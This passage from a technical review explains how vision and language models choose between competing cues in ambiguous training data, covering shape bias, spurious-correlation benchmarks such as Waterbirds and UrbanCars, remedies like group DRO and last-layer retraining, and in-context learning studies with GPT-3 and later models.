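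Training on repainted photographs greatly increased networks' shape bias but barely changed their configural shape score. Adversarial training did the same, which is consistent with Kim and colleagues' doubts about its apparent benefit. Across 86 models, shape bias accounted for only about 41 per cent of the variation in configural scores. A network that favours shape over texture when the two conflict therefore may not have learned to recognise whole shapes.

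Doshi and colleagues also intervened inside DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from pictures without labels. The configural score collapsed when they let each patch of the picture exchange information only with its near neighbours in the middle layers, but hardly changed when they allowed only distant exchanges. This is more direct evidence of how the network recognises the arrangement than the score alone. However, the anagrams are computer-generated paintings and may not represent how parts fit together in real objects.

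Lu and colleagues found a similar gap with pictures in which the elements of a scene form a hidden shape. ResNet-50 identified the shape in 8.7 per cent of the pictures after ordinary training, 14.3 per cent after training on repainted photographs, and 36.2 per cent after training on the strongest visual diet. The benefit of the visual diet therefore extended beyond conflict images, although the network still missed most of the hidden shapes.

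### Where newer models stand

Ordinary image classifiers still tend to classify by texture in conflict tests. Lu and colleagues put the usual shape bias of these classifiers between 20 and 40 per cent, and *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also found that standard networks mostly classified small conflict images by texture. Adding guidance from language during training made them rely more on shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that models that learn to generate images also rely more on shape than standard convolutional networks do. One purely generative model had erratic scores because the part that names the object was untrained, so its shape bias was a ratio of essentially random answers.

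Models trained on pictures and text behave more like people, but how much more depends on the test. CLIP nearly matched people when Burgert and colleagues suppressed single cues, and SigLIP was among the best at anagrams. On the original conflict images, however, Kim and colleagues could not distinguish two of three OpenCLIP models (open versions of CLIP) from models with no preference. All three preferred shape on Kim and colleagues' own test.

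In models that answer questions about pictures, the preference for shape or texture also depends on the prompt. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* shows that a prompt can steer such models towards either cue, although it rarely overcomes their default completely. A shape bias measured with one prompt therefore reflects both the model and the prompt.

In tests by Lu and colleagues, even explicitly asking for the hidden shape did not help general-purpose models much. Gemini 2.0 Flash found it in 21.2 per cent of pictures, GPT-4o in 15.2 per cent and Llama 4 Scout in 12.5 per cent. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

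## Benchmarks with spurious features

Researchers who build benchmarks with spurious features usually control how well each cue predicts the label, unlike the people who collected ImageNet's photographs. In a typical training set, the core cue predicts the label correctly for every item, and the spurious cue does so for about 95 per cent. The two cues conflict in the remaining 5 per cent.

A rule based on the spurious cue alone gets some training items wrong, so such data are not fully ambiguous. A network can still fit every item by following the spurious cue and memorising the exceptions. The benchmarks therefore test whether a network adopts a slightly more predictive cue when a less predictive one is more available. Lim and colleagues found that the spurious cue was more available in the bird and face datasets, where it was also less predictive.

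### Waterbirds and its smallest group

Sagawa and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, the most widely used of these benchmarks, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They took photographs annotated with each bird's species and outline, cut out the birds, and pasted each one onto a picture of water (an ocean or lake) or land (a forest). They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95 per cent of waterbirds appear on water and 95 per cent of landbirds on land.

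Bird and background together define four groups. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on whichever group has the lowest:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (accuracy on group g)

After ordinary training, a pretrained ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 97.3 per cent on new images and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0 per cent. The last column below shows how both can be true. It assumes that the smallest group did worst and uses invented accuracies for the other three groups, chosen to match the reported average.

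| Group | Training images | Share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.5% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 80% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 60% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 95% |

Weighted by group share, these accuracies average 97.3 per cent. If the network classified every waterbird on land correctly, the average would rise by less than half a percentage point. A classifier that used only the background would average 95 per cent, with a worst-group accuracy of zero.

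In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so that there are enough conflicting images to measure accuracy on them. Sagawa and colleagues weight the average accuracy by each group's share of the training set. The unweighted mean of the four accuracies in the table is only 83.6 per cent.

Worst-group accuracy resembles the result of a conflict test, but it also depends on how common each label is. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 62 to 1 in training images with land backgrounds, while waterbirds outnumber landbirds by less than 6 to 1 in those with water backgrounds. The background therefore favors the wrong label more strongly for a waterbird on land than for a landbird on water.

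The network labelled all 56 training images of waterbirds on land correctly but made errors on new ones, which suggests that it had memorised some of the 56. When Sagawa and colleagues penalised large weights strongly enough to prevent a perfect fit, worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7 per cent on the training images and 21.3 per cent on new ones. Average accuracy on new images was still 95.7 per cent.

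Their remedy, *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), reduces the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. It requires a group label for every training image. It also requires a limit on memorisation, because a network that fits every training image leaves almost no loss to reduce in any group. With the strong penalty, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 84.6 per cent.

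### Colored MNIST and CelebA

Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with the label. In one version, digits 0 to 4 have one label and 95 per cent of them are red, while digits 5 to 9 have the other label and 95 per cent of them are blue. Experimenters can easily change the correlation.

CelebA contains 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. The task is to recognise blond hair, with gender as the spurious cue. Only 1,387 of the photographs show blond men. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 94.8 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1 per cent.

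Gender is a much weaker cue than the backgrounds in Waterbirds. About 14 per cent of the photographs show blond women and 41 per cent show men who are not blond, so a rule that called all women blond and all men not blond would be right only 55 per cent of the time. Always answering "not blond" would be right about 85 per cent of the time. Gender is still informative about men, since about 98 per cent of them are not blond. Errors on blond men may therefore reflect both the use of gender and the rarity of blond hair.

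### Fewer conflicting images

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson trained a small network from random starting weights on a version of Colored MNIST with five classes and five colours, and varied the share of conflicting images. The last column shows the results of the retraining method described below.

| Conflicting training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | After retraining the last layer |
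|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 10% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 5% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 0.5% | 0% | 80.4% |
| None | 0% | 77.3% |

The network scored 94.5 per cent when colour and digit were uncorrelated. Colour still had some influence when 20 per cent of images were conflicting, and 0.5 per cent had no visible effect on the worst group.

A pretrained ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 91.9 per cent when bird and background were uncorrelated, 73.8 per cent with the usual 5 per cent of conflicting images, and 38.4 per cent with no conflicting images, which makes the training set fully ambiguous. Another experiment by the same researchers suggests that the network did not prefer the background, although the 38.4 per cent score seems to show that it did.

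Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks to name the background, with the bird as the spurious cue. When bird and background match in every training image, this is the same training problem as naming the bird, because the images and labels are identical. A network that preferred the background should do well when tested on naming it, but worst-group accuracy was only 36.1 per cent.

If the networks trained for the two tests behaved alike, these scores must come from different kinds of conflicting image. The network followed the background about 62 per cent of the time in one kind and the bird about 64 per cent of the time in the other. Following the background for a waterbird on land gives the same label as following the bird for a landbird on water, so the network leaned towards one label whenever the cues disagreed, as the "both" and "either" rules do for the red circles. Worst-group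 accuracy does not show this because it covers only one of the two kinds.

### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still represent the bird well. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network without conflicting images, then tested it with the backgrounds replaced by plain grey. Its worst-group accuracy was 94 per cent, compared with 95.5 per cent for a network trained on grey backgrounds, so the bird alone was evidently enough for classification. They also found that the network's output for a Waterbirds image was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone, which means the background could outweigh the bird.

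Their method, *deep feature reweighting*, changes the votes without changing the representation:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on the full training set.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Collect a small set of images in which all groups are the same size.
4. Train a new last layer on this balanced set.

This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent on Waterbirds and from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent on CelebA. In a Waterbirds network that had seen no conflicting images before its last layer was replaced, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9 to 89.9 per cent.

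The clearest test of an ignored cue used an extended version of Shah and colleagues' two-part pictures. The top half showed a 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed another digit, an item of clothing or a vehicle. When both halves predicted every training label, networks trained from random weights again followed only the top half. Yet when the networks had been trained on pairs of digits, a linear classifier could identify the ignored digit from their last convolutional layer with about 99 per cent accuracy.

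General visual features might be enough to recognise the ignored digit, so this does not by itself show that the network learned it during training. As a control, the researchers trained networks on the top halves alone, then fitted a linear classifier for the bottom halves. The classifier reached 92.5 per cent for digits, 92.1 per cent for clothing and 61.4 per cent for vehicles. Networks trained on whole pictures did better than the control for digits, but about the same for clothing and vehicles. So only the two-digit experiment shows that training on fully redundant cues taught the network about the cue it ignored. When the cues conflicted in 1 per cent of pictures, networks did better than the control in all three cases.

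Retraining the last layer does not always work. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested it on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it could improve performance on the worst group but remained susceptible to spurious cues. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on repainted photographs, its shape bias rose from 21 to 34 per cent, a much smaller rise than Geirhos and colleagues got by training the whole network on them.

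### Pretraining and model size

Much of the success on Waterbirds comes from pretraining on ImageNet, as these worst-group accuracies show.

| Dataset and starting weights | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, pretrained | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Waterbirds, random | 6.9% | 53.9% |
| CelebA, pretrained | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| CelebA, random | 39.8% | 85.0% |

Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, which is too few to learn much about birds from scratch. A pretrained network that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7 per cent when researchers fitted only a new last layer. CelebA, with more than 160,000 photographs, depends much less on pretraining.

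There is less evidence about model size. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) noticed that many ImageNet training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to every validation image, ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

They also compared a base-sized and a large vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet. The watermark lowered overall accuracy by 6.7 points in the base model and 6.1 in the large one. But it raised accuracy on cartons by 34 points in the large model and by 26 in the base model, and misleading backgrounds also hurt the large model slightly more. Size alone therefore gave no consistent protection. Models trained on billions of images lost less overall accuracy, but all of them were affected. All these models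 date from 2023 or earlier.

### Removing one spurious cue among several

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars with two designated spurious cues, whereas Waterbirds has one. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. The background is an urban or rural scene, and to the right of the car is an object such as a stop sign or a cow. The background and the object each match the label in 95 per cent of training images, independently of each other, so both conflict with the label in only one image in 400.

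The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a ResNet-50 lost when one or both cues conflicted with the car. The baseline is its average accuracy on images distributed like the training set.

| Training method | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, labels for both cues | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
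| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |

Labels for one cue reduced the loss when that cue conflicted but more than doubled the loss when the other cue did. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another appear.

They interpret the larger loss as increased reliance on the remaining cue. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows that it can also arise when the network's reliance on that cue has not changed. In a linear model of cues that sometimes err independently, the best classifier gives each cue a weight of log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the cue's predictivity. Its score for the right answer is the total weight of the cues that favour that answer minus the total weight of the others.

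In UrbanCars, the background and the object each indicate the right answer 95 per cent of the time, so each gets 2.94 points. Suppose that a network can read the type of car correctly 99 per cent of the time, which gets 4.60 points. When the network reads the car correctly, the totals for the right answer are as follows.

| Cue in conflict with the car | All three cues used | Background no longer used |
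|---|---|---|
| Background | 4.60 − 2.94 + 2.94 = 4.60 | 4.60 + 2.94 = 7.54 |
| Object | 4.60 + 2.94 − 2.94 = 4.60 | 4.60 − 2.94 = 1.66 |
| Both | 4.60 − 2.94 − 2.94 = −1.28 | 4.60 − 2.94 = 1.66 |

The object has 2.94 points throughout. But when it conflicts with the car, the background no longer helps the car outweigh it, so the margin shrinks and unclear images are more likely to be misclassified. Accuracy improves on images where both cues conflict with the car, as it did in the experiment. The first column also shows why a double conflict did so much more damage than a single one. Following the two spurious cues was not necessarily a mistake on the training distribution, since even the best classifier does so when both oppose a car that it can identify correctly only 99 per cent of the time.

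Alavi tested this account on images of birds pasted onto land or water, some with a watermark. Randomising the background during training lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent on images where only the watermark conflicted. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9 to 86.2 per cent on images where only the background conflicted. Either change improved worst-group accuracy, and both together raised it from 66.5 to 98.2 per cent. However, a trained network may also give more weight to a remaining cue, as gradient starvation would predict. A change in group accuracy does not distinguish that mechanism from the one Alavi tested.

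Reliance on a spurious cue is also harder to detect when there are several. When Alavi trained networks with eight redundant spurious cues, randomising one rarely changed an answer because the others outweighed it. A test that counted changed answers found no spurious cues in three of five training runs. A test that measured changes in the size of the output found all eight.

Some methods try to find the spurious cue from a network's early mistakes. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a network briefly, then gives more weight to the images it got wrong. On UrbanCars, Li and colleagues found that the network mostly followed the background after one pass through the data, but followed the background and the object about equally after two. The stopping time therefore determined which cue the method suppressed. Stopping after one pass reduced the loss from conflicting backgrounds to 8.1 points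 but increased the loss from conflicting objects to 13.3. Stopping after two passes gave losses of 23.3 points for backgrounds and 5.3 for objects.

### Scores in 2026

Alavi's November 2026 comparison of methods gives worst-group accuracies for pretrained ResNet-50s. Some of the methods edit the training images, for example by swapping backgrounds, so that a spurious cue no longer predicts the label.

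| Method | Information about the spurious cue | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| Just Train Twice | Group labels for validation | 80.6% | 71.2% | 49.8% |
| Group DRO | Group labels for training | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | Group labels for a balanced set | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |
| Exact edits | List of candidate cues | 94.0% | 94.1% | Not available |
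| Automatically generated edits | None supplied | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% |

Ordinary training still fails on the smallest groups. Automatically generated edits helped on Waterbirds and UrbanCars but not on CelebA. The system often identified the right cue but failed to change it. Only 14 to 43 per cent of the edits it accepted as valid actually switched the background.

Small differences in score between methods mean little, because scores also depend on the training recipe. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists group DRO at 91.4 per cent on Waterbirds, five points above Alavi's figure. On UrbanCars, last-layer retraining reached about 44.5 per cent in Li and colleagues' 2023 experiments, roughly half its score in Alavi's table.

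Method rankings also differ between benchmarks. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best of 22 methods on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. They measured how much of a task's difficulty comes from its spurious cue by comparing an ordinary network with one trained to give small groups more weight. Method rankings tended to be similar on benchmarks with similar values of this measure, so Bell and colleagues recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most like one's own data.

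### Knowing which cue to avoid

Even when a method trains without group labels, its tuning usually relies on information about the spurious cue. Researchers often choose its settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, and someone had to identify the cue to define those groups. In Waterbirds, the validation set is also balanced like the test set. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set, which practitioners would normally have.

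Group DRO can still help when the group labels are inexact. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9 per cent on the original groups, compared with 86.7 per cent with the gender label and 37.8 per cent for ordinary training with the same weight penalty. This approach still required someone to suspect a cue related to gender.

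A high score therefore shows that a method can suppress a cue the designers have identified, but not whether it would find an unknown cue, or which cue a network would adopt from data that nobody has examined. The carton watermark was in ImageNet for years before Li and colleagues reported it. Other cues are hard to see. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) found that both convolutional networks and transformers could recognise a class from a small set of spatial frequencies, about 5 per cent of those in an image. Networks that relied on these frequencies could still do well on new test sets that preserved texture, so those tests did not reveal the reliance.

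## Language models given ambiguous examples

In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a large body of text. Developers can then teach it a task by *fine-tuning*, which continues training on labelled examples and changes the model's weights, or by *prompting*, which puts a few labelled examples in the model's input and leaves the weights unchanged. In both cases, the examples may fit several rules, and which rule the model adopts depends partly on what it learned in pretraining. According to *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), pretrained networks can have very different inductive biases from networks trained from scratch.

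The best-known experiments used BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3, which developers replaced years ago. These experiments show that pretraining can change which cue a model adopts, but they don't show which cues current models prefer.

### Grammar against surface features

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built 20 ambiguous tasks called the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS). Each task pairs one of four grammatical features, such as the form of the main verb, with one of five surface features, such as sentence length or whether the sentence contains "the".

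| Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" form | Contains "the" | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cats who eat mice are purring. | Yes | Yes | Training, label 1 |
| Cats who are eating mice purr. | No | No | Training, label 0 |
| Cats who eat mice are purring. | Yes | No | Conflict test |
| The cats who are eating mice purr. | No | Yes | Conflict test |

The researchers built the real test sentences from different templates than the training sentences, so that a model could not succeed by recognising a template. They scored each model by the correlation between its answers and the grammatical feature. If a model answers 1 to a share p of the test sentences that have the grammatical feature and to a share q of those that lack it, then

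linguistic bias score = (p − q) / √((p + q)(2 − p − q))

The score is 1 for a model that always follows grammar and −1 for one that always follows the surface feature. A score near 0 is harder to interpret, because a model may be mixing the two cues or giving nearly the same answer to every conflict sentence.

Warstadt and colleagues pretrained twelve RoBERTa models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public RoBERTa model, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words. On control tasks, where only one feature predicted the label, most models scored near the maximum for both grammatical and surface features. However, models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words learned two of the grammatical features poorly.

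Most models could therefore use the grammatical features, but they usually relied on a surface feature when one worked equally well. The researchers measured how strong this tendency was by replacing 0.1, 0.3 or 1 per cent of the training sentences with ones in which only grammar predicted the label.

| Words of pretraining | Preference on fully ambiguous data | Share of unambiguous sentences at which grammar overtook the surface feature |
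|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Surface | Shift still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Surface | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Mixed, leaning towards grammar | Shift under way at 0% |

So models learned to represent grammatical features long before they learned to prefer them. *Mini Minds* (2023) found a similar gap in small language models, which did better on nearly all the control tasks than on the ambiguous ones.

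The preference also depended on which two features competed. Most models followed grammar rather than sentence length even without seeing any unambiguous sentences, but they strongly preferred capitalisation to grammar. When the competing feature was the word "the", only the public model usually followed grammar. That model had also learned from news and web pages, while the other twelve had learned only from Wikipedia and books, so the amount of text may not explain the whole difference.

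### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier.

On ordinary test sentences, the copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and pairs of copies gave the same answer 93.1 per cent of the time on average. The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs in which the second sentence contains only words from the first but does not follow from it. A model gets these pairs wrong if it assumes that shared words mean the second sentence follows from the first.

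| First sentence, and a second that does not follow | Lowest accuracy | Mean | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. / The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. / The author saw the judge. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. / The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
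| The student was stopped by the doctor. / The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

In the last row, where the second sentence did follow from a passive one, every copy was right at least 99 per cent of the time. The copies evidently answered "implies" to nearly all the passive pairs, regardless of who had stopped whom.

This training set consisted of ordinary sentence pairs and was not fully ambiguous, since nobody had made word overlap and grammar equally predictive. Even so, someone who fine-tuned BERT only once could have concluded either that it ignores who did what to whom or that it often gets this right.

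### Why seeds differ

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied the same copies by averaging the weights of two of them in varying proportions:

mixed weights = α · (weights of copy A) + (1 − α) · (weights of copy B)

As α went from 0 to 1, they measured the loss on ordinary sentences. Mixing two copies that both followed word overlap kept the loss low, and so did mixing two that both resisted it. Mixing one of each raised the loss, so the two kinds of copy lay in separate low-loss regions, or basins. (Scimeca and colleagues found low-error paths between image networks that followed different cues, but their paths could bend.)

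The copies that relied less on word overlap were more likely to treat a sentence as implying any complete clause inside it, for example that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" implies "The artist slept." They had therefore not simply learned the right rule, and testing word overlap alone would have overstated how well they did.

Juneja and colleagues followed the models through training on a second task, recognising duplicate questions. Models near the border between basins sometimes crossed it, but those near the centre of a basin became more firmly fixed there. Longer training would not have corrected many of them, so a tester might be able to identify a model's final strategy early. The basins differed somewhat in accuracy on ordinary data as well as in strategy.

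Training data can determine how much random seeds matter. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. In "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the first auxiliary verb is also the main one, so the rules "move the first auxiliary to the front" and "move the main auxiliary to the front" both give the right question. The rules give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only moving the main auxiliary produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

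All the question examples fitted both rules. The models also practised copying statements, and the researchers varied how many of these had a clause in the middle, like the statement about the unicorn that doesn't sing. None of 50 seeds learned the main-verb rule when no copied statement had such a clause, but most did when all of them had one. Copying a statement provides no evidence about how to form a question, so both rules still fitted the training data equally well, but the copied statements changed which rule the models were inclined to use.

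When the training data mixed the two kinds of statement, runs with different random seeds ended with different rules. In some runs, accuracy on conflict sentences settled, always at either 0 or 100 per cent, while other runs kept switching between the rules. Models trained on few distinct sentence structures tended to memorise individual patterns instead of learning either general rule.

McCoy and colleagues suspected that repeating BERT's pretraining as well would make the copies vary even more. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) tested the effect of pretraining seeds using 278 small transformers. In pretraining, the models learned relations between 5,175 cities, such as distances, without seeing any coordinates. In fine-tuning, they learned to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. The four cities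 in each example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, so a model could fit the examples with one map of the world or with two unconnected maps. Only a single map would let it handle test questions that mixed the regions.

The pretraining losses of the 278 models were within a 5 per cent band, but their accuracy on mixed questions ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Yang and Park then fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with fourteen seeds each. Except in borderline cases, the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed. The copies of BERT diverged even though they shared pretrained weights, so the relative importance of the two stages must depend on the task or the model.

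Yang and Park also tested causation by training two poorly generalising models to reproduce the internal activations of a good one. This raised their accuracy after fine-tuning to 28 and 27 per cent. Training them to imitate the good model's outputs left accuracy at about 7 per cent, even though it made their outputs more similar to that model's. Copying activations also helped in Pythia, a family of open language models, but only when the researchers copied the deeper layers.

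Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that language models with different seeds become more alike early in training, then diverge sharply. Larger models later converge again, while smaller ones never do. Size may therefore reduce variation between seeds, but two models that make similar predictions on ordinary text could still adopt different rules from ambiguous examples.

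### An ambiguous prompt

Prompting presents the same problem on a small scale. Suppose a model receives the first four reviews below with their labels, then one of the last two without a label. The next word it predicts is its answer.

| Review | Label in the prompt | Sentiment rule: 1 if positive | Topic rule: 1 if about a film |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moving film with superb acting. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
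| The soup was cold and the waiter was rude. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clever script, and I laughed all the way through. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overpriced pasta and a dirty table. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wonderful noodles and friendly staff. | None (test) | 1 | 0 |
| A dull plot and wooden acting. | None (test) | 0 | 1 |

Each label has one review of six words and one of nine, so length doesn't predict the label. The noodle review separates sentiment from topic, because the sentiment rule gives 1 and the topic rule gives 0. As with the red circles, the tester still needs the answers to both reviews, because a model may combine the two properties. An answer of 1 to both also fits the odd but valid rule "0 if the review mentions a waiter or a table".

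Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave prompts of this kind to two versions of GPT-3. Each prompt had 16 labelled examples, eight per label. The researchers tested the models on 1,200 conflict items, 600 of each kind, and counted how often the answers agreed with each rule.

Both versions used sentiment much more often than topic, length, punctuation and most other alternatives. But when the standard task was to decide whether one sentence implied another or to answer a yes-or-no question about a passage, the original version, davinci, tended to use shallower features such as shared words. The other version, text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions, usually used the feature that the dataset's designers intended.

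Neither version showed a clear preference between using a comment's toxicity and using a property such as the religion it mentioned. The researchers corrected for a general tendency to favour one label, but a model that combined the cues could also produce this result.

*In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) tested whether prompted models used sentence structure or superficial patterns, and also found large differences between models of that period.

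### Instructions and label words

A user who wants the topic rule can say so in an instruction, replace 1 and 0 with "film" and "food", add an explanation to each example, or include reviews that contradict the sentiment rule. Si and colleagues tried all four methods. The first row below shows how often a model followed the intended feature without help, and the other rows show the change in percentage points.

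| Change to the prompt | davinci, towards the standard feature | text-davinci-002, towards the standard feature | davinci, towards the alternative | text-davinci-002, towards the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
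| Half the examples unambiguous | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

(The averages for the standard feature leave out sentiment, which the models already followed almost every time.)

Instructions barely affected davinci but helped text-davinci-002. Still, an instruction to use the alternative feature raised that feature's use to only about 55 per cent on average. Making eight of the sixteen examples unambiguous raised it to about 52 per cent. A learner that trusted the labels and had only these two rules to choose between would need just one unambiguous example.

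The averages do not show how much the results differed between features. When the alternative was whether a text came from a government document or from fiction, meaningful label words raised text-davinci-002's use of it from 28.7 to 95.5 per cent. When the alternative was word overlap, label words and instructions both slightly reduced the model's use of it. The researchers suggest that a prompt may work partly by helping a model identify a task it has already learned. That would explain why a familiar label such as "fiction" can affect the model's choice more than several examples that contradict the other rule.

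### Simpler hypotheses

A preference for sentiment over punctuation may not reflect a preference for simplicity. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) tested simplicity more directly in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, using families of rules in which the complex family can do everything the simple one can.

In one experiment, researchers trained transformers on sequences of symbols. In some sequences, the probability of each symbol depended only on the previous symbol, while in others it depended on the previous three. Any rule based on the last symbol can also be written as a rule based on the last three, so both kinds of rule fit the simpler sequences equally well. When given a new sequence of the simpler kind, the transformers based their predictions on the last symbol alone, but they used all three when the symbols depended on all three.

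A second experiment used weighted sums of, for example, 20 numbers. In the simple tasks, only the first ten affected the sum. If a prompt contains 15 examples of a simple task, a solution that uses all 20 numbers and one that uses only the first ten both fit them perfectly, but they usually give different answers to a new question. The transformers' answers were closer to those of the ten-number solution.

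Deora and colleagues attribute these results to the Bayesian penalty on larger families of rules. With three possible symbols, a rule that uses only the previous symbol has 6 free probabilities, compared with 54 for a rule that uses the previous three symbols.

However, this preference depended on the training data, and appeared when training included both simple and complex tasks. Transformers trained only on the complex sequences continued to use the longer history on simple ones, so the architecture alone did not produce the preference.

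The researchers also gave GPT-4 strings of zeros and ones with labels that fitted two rules: copy the first digit, or take the majority of three chosen digits. If the three are the second, fourth and fifth, the string 10011 has label 1 under both rules, while the test string 10101 has label 1 under the first rule and 0 under the second. Over 50 prompts at each setting, GPT-4 mostly copied the first digit after ambiguous examples, but moved towards the majority rule when only that rule fitted the examples. The copying rule always used the first digit, so GPT-4 may have followed it because that digit came first, because the rule was shorter, or for both reasons. Testing a rule that copies some other digit would help separate these explanations.

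*Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) reports that language models learned concepts from examples more successfully when a shorter logical formula could express them. This is related evidence, but it does not show that models choose the simpler of two concepts when both fit the examples.

Evidence from newer models gives less support to a general preference for simplicity. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) gave models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, facts about invented categories and asked for hypotheses that would explain some observations. With real animals, the observations might be that several rats and squirrels are mammals. "All rodents are mammals" explains them if the model knows that rats and squirrels are rodents. "All rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals" together explain them too, but need two statements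 and make no prediction about mice.

They scored a set of hypotheses that explained everything by how often each statement did explanatory work:

quality = (average uses per proposed statement) / (average uses per statement in the simplest answer)

If the simplest answer has three statements and each helps explain three observations, its average is 3 uses per statement. Five narrower statements used ten times in total average 2, so their quality is 2/3. A set that leaves any observation unexplained scores 0.

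GPT-5.4 and the earlier reasoning model o3 did better than an older open model, Llama 3. In the simpler invented worlds, their hypotheses often explained nearly all the observations. But they gave the simplest explanation noticeably less often, even with prompts designed to improve reasoning. Common faults included ignoring the hierarchy of categories and restating an observation as its own explanation.

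This is compatible with the results with GPT-4. Deora and colleagues inferred a rule from the model's answer to a new item, whereas Sun and Saparov asked models to write out their hypotheses. A model may choose the simpler of two explanations when both are easy to find, but fail to find the simplest one in a large hierarchy. Stronger models have appeared since GPT-5.4, and they may find it more often.

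### Unknown pretraining data

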